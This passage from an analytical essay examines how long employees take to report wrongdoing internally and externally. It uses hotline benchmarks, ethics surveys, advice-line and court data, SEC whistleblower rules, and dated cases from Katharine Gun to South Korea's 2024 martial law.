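NAVEX has no category for a covert seizure of power. An employee who noticed an executive diverting computing capacity might report it under misuse of assets, where the median gap between incident and report is 9 days. One who noticed someone copying a secret model might choose business integrity, where the median is 8 days. But these categories also include conduct that is easy to see, such as a colleague taking tools home. If the plotters falsified records, the accounting figures are probably a better guide.

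### Regional differences and missing employers

In NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026), the median gap was 7 days for organizations with headquarters in North America, 13 for those in Europe and 14 for those in Asia and the Pacific. NAVEX sets aside its South American figures because a few outliers could distort the small sample. About 82% of all reports came from North America, so the global median mostly reflects practice there.

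NAVEX suggests that North American employees may report sooner because they trust their employers to act. They are also somewhat more willing to give their names. At the median North American organization, 52% of reports were anonymous, compared with about 60% elsewhere. But record-keeping could explain some of the difference in speed. North American organizations logged 42% of their reports through channels other than phone and web, compared with 29% in Asia and the Pacific. If people mention a problem to their manager sooner than they fill in a form, organizations that log those conversations will appear to have employees who report sooner.

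NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it benefits if employers see a busy hotline as a sign of health. That gives it no obvious reason to misstate the gap, but its benchmark covers only customers that received at least ten reports in the year. The data therefore leave out employers with no reporting system and those where almost nobody dares to use one.

### The survey figure of 70% within a week

Surveys can reach people who never used a hotline. The brief from the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics gives survey figures of 70% reporting within a week and another 15% within a month. These figures suggest that people report sooner than the hotline records imply.

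The brief cites an "EthicsStat" from November 2021. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *About EthicsStat* describes these as short monthly summaries of the association's research, including its Global Business Ethics Survey. The figures probably come from the 2020 round of that survey, which covered ten countries. In that round, according to the Initiative's *Stat of the Week* (2022), 45% of employees who observed misconduct told their supervisor, close to the 44% in the brief.

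These percentages almost certainly cover only people who reported. Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) also gives the share of all observers in the 2020 survey who reported at least some of the misconduct they saw. The median across the ten countries was 81%, so 85% of all observers could not have reported within a month. Even in the United States, where 86% reported, a figure of 85% for all observers would mean that only one in a hundred took longer than a month to report.

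Multiplying the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate for all observers:

81% × 70% = 57% reported within a week

81% × 85% = 69% reported within a month

Both estimates are probably too high. In 2017, 69% of surveyed Americans who had seen misconduct answered yes when asked whether they had reported it. In 2020, respondents could answer that they had reported all, some or none of the behaviours they saw, and the association acknowledges that this change may explain the rise to 86%. Someone who reported one of five incidents counts as a reporter under the new wording. With the 2017 rate, the estimates fall to 48% within a week and 59% within a month.

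The average also doesn't show the large difference by rank. In the US, 95% of top managers who observed misconduct said they had reported it, but only 64% of employees without management roles did. Among those employees, 35% said they had left an incident unreported because they did not expect the company to correct it, and 32% because they did not trust it to keep the report anonymous.

The survey and the hotline records differ most over the first week. In the survey, 70% of reporters said they had reported by then, compared with 46% in the rough calculation from NAVEX's averages. After a month the figures are much closer, at 85% and 81%. One likely reason is that the survey counts from when someone observes the misconduct, whereas NAVEX counts from the incident. The survey also includes informal reports to a supervisor, which may never reach NAVEX's records. If an employee told her supervisor,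 heard nothing for three weeks and then called the hotline, the two sources would record very different delays.

The survey may also understate how long people wait, since many may prefer to remember acting promptly. Many of its questions cover only the previous 12 months. If the timing question did too, it would miss people who had kept quiet for years and those still deciding whether to report.

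### How long employers take to close a case

NAVEX measures how long employers take to investigate a report by counting the calendar days between receiving it and closing the case. The typical organization's median rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. The middle half of organizations had medians between 16 and 51 days, and a tenth had medians of 88 days or more.

NAVEX suggests that staff cuts and more complex cases may be slowing investigators, and that AI tools may add work because people have to check their output. But the figure based on organizations' means stayed at 42 days, so it is not clear that investigations slowed overall. In 2025, fewer cases closed very quickly, but fewer also lasted for months.

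Some of the increase may reflect a change in how employers record cases. In 2024, employers closed 25% to 37% of cases on the day they arrived, depending on the category, compared with 15% to 25% in 2025. NAVEX warns that many of these cases are not finished, because the compliance office has only passed them to another department and marked them closed. If employers did this less often in 2025, the recorded time would rise even if investigators worked as fast as before.

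Serious and complicated allegations take longer to report. The median was 68 days for bribery (down from 92 the year before), 40 for accounting, 30 for misuse of assets, 26 for data privacy, and 16 for an imminent threat to people, animals or property. Accounting concerns take longer both for people to report and for employers to deal with. The median also varied by location, from 26 days for organizations based in North America to 51 for those in Europe.

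The engineer in the invented case waited 70 days for the compliance office before she wrote to a regulator. The median case closes sooner than that at about 84% of organizations. But she might have waited just as long at a company with a much shorter median, because half of a company's cases take longer than its median.

Wrongdoing may continue after a case is closed. The employer may have found the allegation unproven, and even among confirmed cases about 14% ended in no action. The benchmark also does not give the date when the employer first intervened, which matters more than the closing date if the harm could become irreversible within weeks. A company might suspend an executive's access on the first day and spend two months investigating, or it might let the executive carry on until the investigation ends.

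### Academic research on hotline records

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from NAVEX's records, made between 2004 and 2017 to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. NAVEX gave them the data without names or anything reporters had written in their own words.

Accounting concerns made up 0.7% of these reports, an even smaller share than in the 2025 benchmark, although US law requires public companies to have a hotline for them. The share fell after the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 offered rewards for reporting to the SEC. Some employees may have taken their concerns to the SEC instead, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of report increased.

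The hotline forms also record how the reporter learned of the activity and how long it had been going on. This information could help correct the benchmark's gap by separating people who saw an incident themselves from those who heard about it later. The distinction matters because second-hand reports can be credible. In *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data*, Welch and Penman (2021) report that employers were more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones, and more likely to confirm reports with fewer details.

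A witness who delays to collect more evidence may therefore be waiting unnecessarily. The results don't prove this, because people may pass on a second-hand story only when it is serious or when several colleagues believe it. Penman is also NAVEX's chief risk and compliance officer, and the company benefits from the message that employers should welcome every report.

Stubben and Welch's main finding is that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they did face them. Their summary of an earlier version of the study, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the difference between an average company and a fairly active one. Over the next three years, the more active company had 6.9% fewer pending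 lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that it was reported to regulators more often.

Companies with more active hotlines did not have more lawsuits, as they should have if busy hotlines mainly reflected widespread wrongdoing. Stubben and Welch think the reports help managers fix problems early. But well-run companies might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the study measured how many reports companies received, not how quickly people made them. It therefore cannot show that an earlier report would have prevented more harm.

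The earlier version also gives reason to think that hotlines work less well when the wrongdoers are in charge. Employees used them less at companies with weaker governance, and at companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Stubben and Welch suggest that managers who manipulate earnings may choose not to promote a hotline, although an active hotline may also discourage manipulation. If lack of promotion explains the pattern, NAVEX's 8-day median mostly reflects companies whose managers wanted to hear from their staff.

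## Surveys, advice-line cases and court files: inside first, outside rarely

Hotline records end when the employer closes the case, so they can't show whether the person then gave up, tried someone else or wrote to a regulator. Surveys, advice-line notes and court files cover more of what people do next. In all of them, most people who report start inside the organization. The surveys and advice-line notes, which also cover people who report only internally, suggest that most never report outside it.

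### How many people ever report outside

The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) draws on a 2011 survey of American private-sector employees. In the previous 12 months, 45% had observed misconduct, and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported, 18% told someone outside the company at some point, and 84% of that group had reported internally first. Only 3% of first reports went outside, and about half of the people who made them later told their employer.

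These figures give a rough value for the first factor in the earlier formula, the share of witnesses who ever report outside:

65% × 18% = 12%

So even if every external report came in time, only about one witness in eight would have made one.

The 12% figure may be too low for a serious plot, because the survey covered all kinds of misconduct, including lying to employees and running personal errands on company time, and few people would write to a regulator about those. When the Ethics Resource Center asked employees what would make them go outside, 82% said a big enough crime, 76% said possible harm to people, and 65% said a company that did nothing about their internal report.

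But these are stated intentions, and the Amsterdam students overestimated their own whistleblowing about sevenfold. Another reason to doubt the survey answers is that they were nearly the same for people who had recently reported misconduct and people who had seen it and kept quiet. Among those who had reported, 83% said they would go outside over a very serious crime, compared with 84% of those who had kept quiet.

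Distrust of the people in charge makes external reports more common. Among employees who reported wrongdoing, 14% of those who trusted senior management told someone outside the organization, compared with 30% of those who did not. Distrust has much less effect on where people report first. Even among employees who doubted the ethics of their top managers, only 5% went outside first, compared with 1% of the rest.

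Australian public servants seem even less likely to report outside their organization. Vandekerckhove and Phillips summarize a 2008 study by Donkin, Smith and Brown, which found that 97% of whistleblowing began internally and 90% stayed internal. The study used two surveys, with averages of 1.9 and 4.3 attempts to raise a concern. These averages are hard to compare because one survey asked whom people told first, second and so on, while the other asked whom they told first and then who else they told, in any order.

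### What 868 callers to an advice line had tried

Vandekerckhove and Phillips could follow the order of events more closely. Their cases come from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises people on how to raise a concern but does not investigate. Its advisers took notes on each call so they could continue the case if the person called again. Vandekerckhove and Phillips coded calls from August 2009 to December 2010, recording up to four attempts to raise a concern for each of 868 people, for a total of 1,516 attempts.

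| Attempt | People | Inside | Outside | Trade union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 868 | 89.6% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Second | 484 | 72.3% | 23.8% | 3.9% |
| Third | 142 | 59.9% | 35.9% | 4.2% |
| Fourth | 22 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 4.5% |
| All attempts | | 80.7% | 16.6% | 2.7% |

The outside column appears to include a few people who told customers, funders or a colleague. Vandekerckhove and Phillips do not say how many of the 868 people ever went outside, but their figures put the share between 18% and 29%. At least 158 people did, because their last recorded attempt was to a regulator or another outside body, and at most 252 did, because there were only 252 outside attempts.

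Insiders went first to their line manager in 52% of cases and to someone in higher management in another 22%. At the second attempt, 14% went to a line manager and 33% to higher management. The share who used a specialist channel, such as audit, compliance or a hotline, rose from 4% to 10%. The share who went to a regulator rose from 4% to 11%, and the share who went to other outside bodies, such as the police, members of parliament and campaign groups, rose from under 3% to 11%. Hardly anyone went to a journalist at either attempt.

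Vandekerckhove and Phillips think that people look for a more independent recipient each time they report. On this view, someone whose line manager has done nothing looks for a person with less stake in the matter. A director or an auditor may seem independent enough, so going outside comes late in the search. The figures fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if employees were just following a written procedure to start with their manager and work upwards.

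Some callers told the same line manager twice, or went to compliance and then back to higher management, instead of turning to someone more independent each time. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think this shows how long people go on assuming that senior managers act in good faith. It can take several disappointing replies before they conclude that the people in control are unable or unwilling to act.

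A confidential hotline also gives less protection to people who have already spoken to a manager, as most people who used a specialist channel had. When an investigation began, someone in management could guess who had prompted it.

The sample leans towards failed attempts, so the share of all whistleblowers who need a second attempt is probably below 56%. The notes also leave out anything callers did after their last call. Of the callers, 38% first rang after one attempt and 39% after two. The drop from 484 people at the second attempt to 142 at the third therefore partly reflects people who stopped calling, some of whom may have gone on to a regulator.

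### What the attempts achieved and how long they took

The advisers' notes often record what callers thought their report had achieved. Vandekerckhove and Phillips counted a result as positive if the wrongdoing had stopped or if the caller had high expectations of an investigation. By that standard, 16% of first attempts and 25% of second attempts succeeded. The recipient made a large difference at the first attempt:

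| First recipient | Cases with a known result | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 349 | 11% |
| Higher management | 153 | 20% |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 21 | 38% |
| Regulator | 19 | 53% |
| Other outside body | 14 | 64% |

The last three rows cover so few people that the order among them could be due to chance. People may also choose a regulator when they have a strong case, which would make regulators look more effective than they are. Most of the positive results were investigations. Across the first three attempts, the notes give a result for 69 reports to regulators, and the wrongdoing had stopped in only two of them.

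Vandekerckhove and Phillips counted attempts rather than days, and neither the Ethics Resource Center nor the court-file study described below measured how long people spent raising concerns internally. In 43% of the advice-line cases, the wrongdoing had lasted less than six months, so six months is probably a loose upper limit on how long those callers had been raising it.

The number of internal attempts gives a rough estimate of the wait. Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that people generally make two or even three internal attempts before an external one. If someone waited for the outcome each time, and each case took NAVEX's typical 28 days to close, two attempts would take eight weeks and three would take twelve. The invented engineer made only one internal attempt and waited ten weeks. This estimate describes patient people who trust the process, since a frightened or angry employee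 could go to three managers in an afternoon.

### False Claims Act suits and SEC awards

Court files cover people who reported outside their organization, and show whether they had reported inside first. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered, an arrangement known as *qui tam*. For *Impact of Qui Tam Laws on Internal Compliance* (2010), staff at the National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, found 128 federal district court decisions from 2007 to 2010 that involved the Act's ban on retaliation. They excluded 21 that were unsuitable or did not show how the employee had reported. In 96 of the remaining 107 (89.7%), the employee had first told a supervisor or compliance department.

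That figure is probably too high for *qui tam* whistleblowers in general. Every case in the sample included a claim of retaliation, and employers can retaliate only against someone they know or suspect has reported. An employee who went to the government without the employer ever finding out would have no such claim, so the sample would exclude them.

The National Whistleblowers Center also summarizes interviews, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2010, with 22 whistleblowers who won large drug-fraud cases. All 18 who worked for the companies they reported had first tried to fix the problem internally. The other four did not work for those companies.

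The Center submitted its count to the SEC, which was then writing the rules for its own reward programme. Companies feared that rewards would lead employees to bypass their compliance departments, but the Center concluded that rewards had no effect on internal reporting. Its data can't establish that, because it had no comparison group of similar employees with no prospect of a reward. The data do show that employees who could receive a large payment may still report internally first.

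People often quote a similar figure for the SEC's programme, taken from the SEC's annual reports. In 2015, according to Crowell & Moring's *2015 SEC Whistleblower Report Highlights Successes and Trends*, it was about 80%, counting people who had either raised the matter internally or known that the company was already aware of it. For the 2021 fiscal year, the law firm Jackson Lewis gives the figure as over 75% of the award recipients who were insiders, who made up about 60% of all recipients. Both figures include people who said nothing to their employer because they knew it was already aware, so the share who reported internally must be lower, by an unknown amount.

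More recent figures are missing. A University of Kansas law professor points out in *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) that the SEC's annual reports gave the proportion who had reported internally every year from fiscal year 2014 until the 2022 report, which omitted it without explanation. The *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (SEC, 2026) does not give it either.

All these counts cover only people who reported outside, and record what they had done before. They can't show how many colleagues reported inside and stopped there, so a figure like 89.7% doesn't mean that internal reports usually lead to external ones.

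### Why people wait or stay silent

In 2016 the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, published *Why Whistleblowers Wait* to explain to the SEC why whistleblowers delay. The paper drew on the group's casework and a survey with 1,366 respondents, including lawyers and support organizations as well as whistleblowers. *Newly Released Government Accountability Project White Paper*, a summary by Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists the main reasons people gave for hesitating, even before reporting internally. They feared retaliation or thought a report would be futile. They also wanted to confirm their suspicion, learn the extent of the wrongdoing, and weigh the risk of reprisal against the good they might do.

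More time passed after the internal report. Companies often failed to respond or stonewalled, and people considered going further only after growing frustrated. They then had to learn how the SEC's programme worked, gather more evidence and protect themselves legally. The summary gives no percentages, so it's unclear which reason matters most. Both organizations also wanted the SEC to be more lenient about delay, so they had little reason to dwell on people who waited for a larger award.

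In the Ethics Resource Center's surveys from 2000 to 2011, between 35% and 47% of those who saw misconduct told nobody who could act on it. In 2005, 59% of those who stayed silent said they had expected no corrective action, 46% had feared retaliation, and 39% had doubted that they could stay anonymous. In addition, 24% thought someone else would report, which is the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané described. And 18% did not know whom to contact, which should be the easiest of these problems to fix.

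Some people stay silent because they don't see the conduct as wrong. The Ethics Resource Center asked employees whether they had observed misconduct, and separately whether they had seen any of a list of specific behaviours. 45% said yes to the general question, less than half the share who had seen something on the list, which implies that over 90% had seen at least one listed behaviour. The list included minor matters, so many of these people may have judged sensibly that there was nothing to report. But people who never think of an event as misconduct are not counted in the surveys as silent witnesses.

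People with more financial security or less fear of retaliation report wrongdoing more often. In 2011, 78% of observers whose finances had improved over two years reported what they saw, compared with 57% of those whose finances had worsened. The rate was 74% among those who felt able to question management without retaliation and 51% among those who did not.

Legal uncertainty adds to the fear. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office interviewed six organizations that advise on disclosures. Most said that vague or sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are. Two mentioned the cost of asking a lawyer. One said that some people fear being blacklisted across their field even more than the retaliation they expect from their employer.

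### How often employers retaliate

According to the CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012), 22% of American employees who reported misconduct in the 2011 survey said they had suffered retaliation, up from about 15% in 2009. Most of them had reported only to a supervisor or another manager, so the 22% figure mainly measures the risk of reporting internally.

The advice-line callers fared worse, as expected in a group of people seeking advice. The notes record how management responded to the first attempt in 331 of the 868 cases. Of those callers, 7% received support, 64% faced punishment short of dismissal, such as ostracism, blocked access to email or demotion, and 29% lost their jobs. If the other 537 callers faced no retaliation, about 35% of all callers faced it after a first attempt, including 11% who lost their jobs.

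Among cases with a recorded response, the share of people who lost their jobs rose to 37% after the second attempt and 44% after the third. Persistence may provoke employers, but the share could also rise because people with reasonable employers have less need to try again.

Retaliation can also lead insiders to report outside the organization, since it made many of the whistleblowers Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more determined. Most of the interviewees had told their line manager and then senior management, and considered outside authorities only after both had failed them.

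If that pattern is typical, the length of the internal stage depends heavily on how managers respond. The engineer may go straight to a regulator if her manager fires her on the day she reports, but she could wait for weeks if the manager thanks her, opens an inquiry and asks for patience.

### The SEC's 120 days and its penalties for delay

US securities law is unusual in setting a grace period, 120 days, for employees who report internally before going to the SEC. The SEC pays only for original information, so without the grace period an employee who told the company first could lose an award to a colleague who went straight to the SEC. If the employee reports to the SEC within the 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. The invented engineer wrote to a regulator 70 days after she told the compliance office. If she had been reporting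 securities fraud to the SEC, it would have treated her information as if it had arrived on 9 April instead of 18 June.

For some people, the same 120 days are a waiting period. Directors, officers, and compliance and audit staff generally cannot receive an award for reporting what they learn in those roles until 120 days after they have told the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. They can report to the SEC sooner and still be eligible if they reasonably believe that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

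The SEC accepts reports from the first day, so nobody has to use the 120 days. But the grace period removes one reason to hurry, and the waiting period gives the people best placed to notice financial wrongdoing a reason to delay. Four months is short compared with a fraud that lasts for years, but a plot that needs only 90 days would be over before the 120 days had passed.

In fiscal year 2025, the SEC gave awards to 48 people and cut eight awards for unreasonable delay, but its annual report does not give the length of the delays. The rules do not set a number of days after which a delay becomes unreasonable. The SEC says that early reports let it protect investors quickly, collect evidence while it is still easy to get, and bring claims before they expire. In a November 2015 order quoted by Constantine Cannon, it also said that whistleblowers should not be able to gain by waiting as the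 wrongful profits grow.

A whistleblower who delays unreasonably can lose much of an award. Where the maximum award would not exceed $5 million, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30% of the money collected, but an unreasonable delay removes that presumption. If the SEC collected $10 million, the whistleblower would normally expect $3 million, but might get as little as $1 million after a long delay. The Government Accountability Project asked the SEC to presume that a report is timely unless it finds deliberate delay, and to consider how the employer had responded to an internal report.

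The law on retaliation gives employees a reason to report to the SEC sooner. *Reforming Dodd-Frank from the Whistleblower's Vantage* (Evans, Sipe and colleagues, 2021) explains *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about an employee who had told senior managers, but not the SEC, about suspected securities violations. The Court decided that the Dodd–Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not protect Somers, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. An employee who uses the grace period therefore keeps a claim to an award but lacks that Act's protection until they report to the SEC, although other laws may protect them.

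### Whether to report inside first

People inside a company can often check a concern in an hour, while a regulator would need months. They know which meter is faulty and who approved an odd payment, and they can revoke someone's access the same day. The Ethics Resource Center adds that a supervisor who knows the employee can ask questions and get a fuller picture than an anonymous tip would give.

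Internal reporting also filters out mistakes. The median organization in NAVEX's data confirmed only 44% of the allegations on which it reached a conclusion. If all such allegations went to outsiders first, regulators would spend much of their time on misunderstandings, and innocent people would face public accusations. Regulators already have a heavy workload. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people.

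Reporting outside the organization does not guarantee a quick resolution either. Evans and colleagues recount the case of Darren Sewell, an executive at a health insurer who filed a False Claims Act suit against his employer and worked with the FBI. The company settled only after the Justice Department joined the suit, seven years after Sewell filed it and two years after he died.

These advantages depend on the report reaching someone willing and able to stop the wrongdoing. In 72% of the advice-line cases, the wrongdoer outranked the caller. This may not matter if someone more senior is honest, but employees are not always good at finding that person. Dworkin and Baucus (1998), as summarized by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, examined 33 legal cases of employees fired for whistleblowing. Most of those who reported internally had gone to managers involved in the wrongdoing. Internal reporters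 usually failed to stop it and tended to be fired at once, whereas people who had gone outside tended to be fired later.

A compliance department can also be involved in the wrongdoing. The National Whistleblowers Center describes an employee of a mental health provider in Indiana who discovered, during a government audit, that the company's audit team was altering records and had forged signatures. He had no obvious person to tell inside the company, and he went directly to federal prosecutors. He was the only one of the five compliance employees in the Center's sample who did not try to report internally first.

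An internal report to the wrong person wastes time and warns the wrongdoers, who can then destroy evidence, cut off the employee's access or finish what they are doing sooner. Two of the organizations that GAO interviewed wanted reporting channels that management cannot track, because many employers can monitor staff communications and may find evidence of a disclosure.

Whether it is better to report inside first can depend on how much time is left. Suppose an internal report has a 16% chance of stopping some wrongdoing and an external report has a 53% chance. These figures, used only as an illustration, are the shares of positive results in the advice-line cases for all first attempts and for first attempts to a regulator. If there is time for both, reporting inside and then outside gives a 61% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.84 × 0.47), assuming that the internal report does not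 make the external one less likely to work. If there is time for only one, reporting inside gives a 16% chance, compared with 53% for reporting outside.

If the leaders are honest, though, and an internal report has an 80% chance of working, the engineer should start inside even if she has time for only one attempt. She may not know whether they are honest, since a false usage record can look the same whether one executive is acting alone or the whole leadership is involved. She could tell the company and a regulator on the same day, which would save time. But she would lose the chance to clear up a misunderstanding privately, and the executive would still be warned if the compliance office leaked the report.

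## Dated case histories of fast and slow disclosures

Even if the engineer told a regulator on the day she became convinced, the regulator might take weeks to act. Well-documented public cases often include dates that show both how long the insider waited and how long the recipient took to act. Two of the five cases here were fast, two were slow, and the fifth, South Korea's martial law of December 2024, was an actual attempt to seize power. The cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how common either speed is.

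### Two disclosures within weeks

Katharine Gun was a Mandarin translator at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. According to Just Security, she and others in her office received an email on 31 January 2003 from Frank Koza, an official at the US National Security Agency. He asked for help spying on members of the UN Security Council, whose votes could give an invasion of Iraq UN backing. Gun thought about it over the weekend, then gave a copy to a friend who knew journalists. According to an interview with Gun on ZNetwork, the copy went to the journalist Yvonne Ridley and then to Martin Bright of the Observer, a British newspaper, which published it on 2 March.

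Gun recognized the wrongdoing almost immediately, partly because she was already suspicious, knowing that the intelligence on Iraq's weapons was less certain than politicians claimed. She also didn't report it internally first, so her own delay was only a few days.

The other four weeks passed after Gun had handed over the memo. According to the New Statesman, the Observer hesitated because it supported the war and because someone had torn off the part of the email that identified the sender, so anyone could have typed the rest. Gun had used intermediaries, which helped to hide her identity but made her evidence harder to check, because reporters could not go back to her with questions. Sources told the defence correspondent, Peter Beaumont, that the language was consistent with the two agencies, but one intelligence contact suggested that the memo could be a Russian forgery.

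The invasion began on 20 March, 48 days after the email. Publication 18 days earlier did not prevent it. If Gun had waited 108 days to report outside her organization, as the invented engineer did, the war would already have been under way for two months.

The complaint about President Donald Trump's call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, took about twice as long to become public. Trump pressed Zelensky on 25 July 2019 to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election. On 12 August, an intelligence officer filed a complaint, which TIME later printed in full. The officer had not been on the call and relied on more than half a dozen officials, who over four months had described the call and related events.

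The officer had tried an internal route first. The New York Times later reported that a colleague took the concern to the CIA's top lawyer on the officer's behalf. The officer then grew worried about how the CIA was handling it and spoke to an aide on the House Intelligence Committee, who suggested finding a lawyer and filing a formal complaint. If the call prompted the officer to act, all of this took at most 18 days.

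The officer addressed the complaint to the chairs of the congressional intelligence committees, but had to submit it through an inspector general, who by law had 14 days to review it. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) took all 14 days and wrote to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on 26 August. Maguire then had seven days to pass the complaint to Congress, according to JURIST's *Whistleblower complaint publicly released for Trump-Ukraine phone call* (2019), but he withheld it. His lawyers argued that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern.

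Congress learned of the complaint on 9 September, when the inspector general wrote to the leaders of the House committee. The public could read the complaint on 26 September, 45 days after the officer filed it. If Maguire had met his deadline, Congress would still have received it 39 days after the call. The officer promptly used a clear legal route, but the complaint had to go through an official who answered to the president.

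On 11 September, two days after Congress learned of the complaint, the White House released military aid it had been withholding from Ukraine. The complaint, which had not yet been published, may have prompted the release, but members of Congress were also pressing for the aid.

### Two disclosures that took more than a year

Thomas Tamm was a lawyer in a Justice Department unit that handled wiretaps of suspected terrorists and spies. He noticed that some cases followed a special procedure, and colleagues would refer only to "the program", a secret NSA operation that eavesdropped on Americans' international calls and emails without court warrants. *The Fed Who Blew the Whistle* (Isikoff, 2008), the main account of what Tamm did next, reports that he questioned his supervisors, who told him to drop the subject, although one volunteered that the program was probably illegal. He also asked a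 former colleague who was working for the Senate Judiciary Committee, but she would not discuss it.

Tamm slept badly for weeks. In the spring of 2004, he called Eric Lichtblau, a reporter at the New York Times, from a pay phone in a subway station. The Ridenhour Prizes, which gave Tamm an award in 2009, notes that Lichtblau found him "maddeningly vague", mostly because Tamm did not know exactly what the programme was. The date he first became suspicious is unclear, so he could have waited anywhere from several weeks to many months.

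The Times published the story in December 2005. Tamm said he had called the newspaper 18 months earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He leaked spy program* (2008). The reporters also relied on other sources, since a vague tip from a stranger proves little. But checking does not explain most of the delay, because the Times acknowledged in the article that it had held the story for a year after White House officials asked it not to publish. Its editor, Bill Keller, later confirmed that a draft had existed before the presidential election of November 2004. Voters therefore chose a president without knowing about the programme, although an insider had tipped off the newspaper about six months earlier.

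Theranos, a blood-testing company that investors valued at about $9 billion, operated for years in what *The Theranos mess* (Primack, 2015) calls near-total secrecy. Tyler Shultz, a young employee whose grandfather George Shultz was a director, concluded that the company was doctoring research and ignoring failed quality checks. He raised this with the founder, Elizabeth Holmes. In 2014, he anonymously emailed New York officials who ran a testing programme in which Theranos was enrolled (Longreads, 2016). He also warned his grandfather, and their relationship became strained. Tyler Shultz resigned in April 2014, after about eight months at the company.

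Shultz's complaint to New York led to no visible action. The public learned of the problems in October 2015, about 18 months after the email, when John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal published an investigation for which Shultz was a source. Carreyrou had begun work early in 2015, so he was reporting for roughly eight of those months, and the rest passed before any journalist was investigating.

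Shultz's colleague Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, also complained internally and resigned in April 2014. About 17 months later, in September 2015, she wrote to the federal regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). She could no longer be fired after she resigned, but she still had reason to fear the company because it could sue her. Its lawyers had already sent her a threatening letter by the time she wrote to CMS.

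The regulator acted more quickly than Cheung had. A later letter from CMS says that its visit was both a routine recertification and a response to complaints, and that inspectors finished on site on 20 November. In late January 2016, four months after Cheung's letter, the regulator found that the laboratory's practices posed an immediate danger to patients, as KFF Health News' *CMS* (2016) reported.

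The South Korean case matters most here because a late report about a seizure of power may achieve nothing. In the Theranos case, a late report was still worth making because the company had not stopped testing patients' blood.

### Who knew about martial law in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. Commanders sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission, and organized teams to arrest politicians. Lawmakers got into the Assembly and voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. Before dawn, Yoon agreed to lift it.

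Prosecutors and a district court disagree about how long Yoon had been preparing to declare martial law. In February 2026 the court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, but found that he had decided on martial law only two days before declaring it. The Korea Times' *Special counsel finds signs of martial law preparations since early 2024* (2026) contrasts that finding with those of two teams of special prosecutors. One team argued that planning began before October 2023, and the other found signs that a military intelligence unit, the Defense Counterintelligence Command, was preparing in the first half of 2024.

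The evidence for the longer timeline is mixed. Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection Concludes 180-Day Probe* (2025) describes a retired general's notebook that listed military appointments matching those Yoon made in October 2023. It also mentions a former senior intelligence official who testified to hearing of a plan for martial law as early as July or August 2022. But the Miami Herald reported that the district court did not accept the notebook as evidence.

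Later rulings suggest that two days is too short. In September 2026 another court convicted the counterintelligence commander, Yeo In-hyung, and found that he had prepared over a long period, as Choi (최, 2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court found that Yoon had approved the October 2024 drone flights into North Korea to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The findings are compatible if Yoon prepared for months and chose the date shortly beforehand. The appeal ruling in the insurrection case, due on 26 January 2027, may settle the matter.

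Several senior people heard talk of drastic action long before December. At a dinner on 29 March 2024, Yoon spoke of "extraordinary measures" in front of Yeo, future defence minister Kim Yong-hyun, then defence minister Shin Won-sik and the head of the spy agency. In February 2025 Shin testified that he had told Yoon this was inappropriate, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Yoon's Witness' Shin Won-sik*. By September 2026 he had softened his account. Financial News' *Shin Won-sik Says Yoon's Remarks on the Military's Role* (2026) reports him saying that Yoon had only been venting frustration and that Shin's own memories of a coup in 1979 had made him oversensitive.

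Shin gave two accounts of what he had understood at the dinner, and only one makes him a witness to a plot. He may have been protecting Yoon, or he may have been right that the remark was ambiguous at the time. The change in his account shows how unreliable recognition dates are.

Yeo's testimony suggests that talk of martial law had spread among senior commanders by the autumn. In Financial News' *Yeo In-hyung* (2026), he explains a note on his phone from 5 November, 28 days before the declaration. He says that he and the heads of three other major commands were fed up with the talk, and that one of them, Kang Ho-pil, was ready to leave the army over it. As a defendant, Yeo had good reason to portray the generals as opponents, and prosecutors have charged Kang with taking part. But if Yeo was telling the truth, men who commanded thousands of troops objected to martial law among themselves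 and told nobody outside who could have prepared for it.

Lower ranks saw signs only shortly before the declaration of martial law. The Korea Times' *Former defense minister warned of leaks before martial law declaration, reports say* (2024) describes units whose commanders cancelled or cut back regular training in the final week. One official recalled sensing that something unusual was happening. Training can be cancelled for many innocent reasons, and a soldier who noticed would have had at most a week to work out the actual one.

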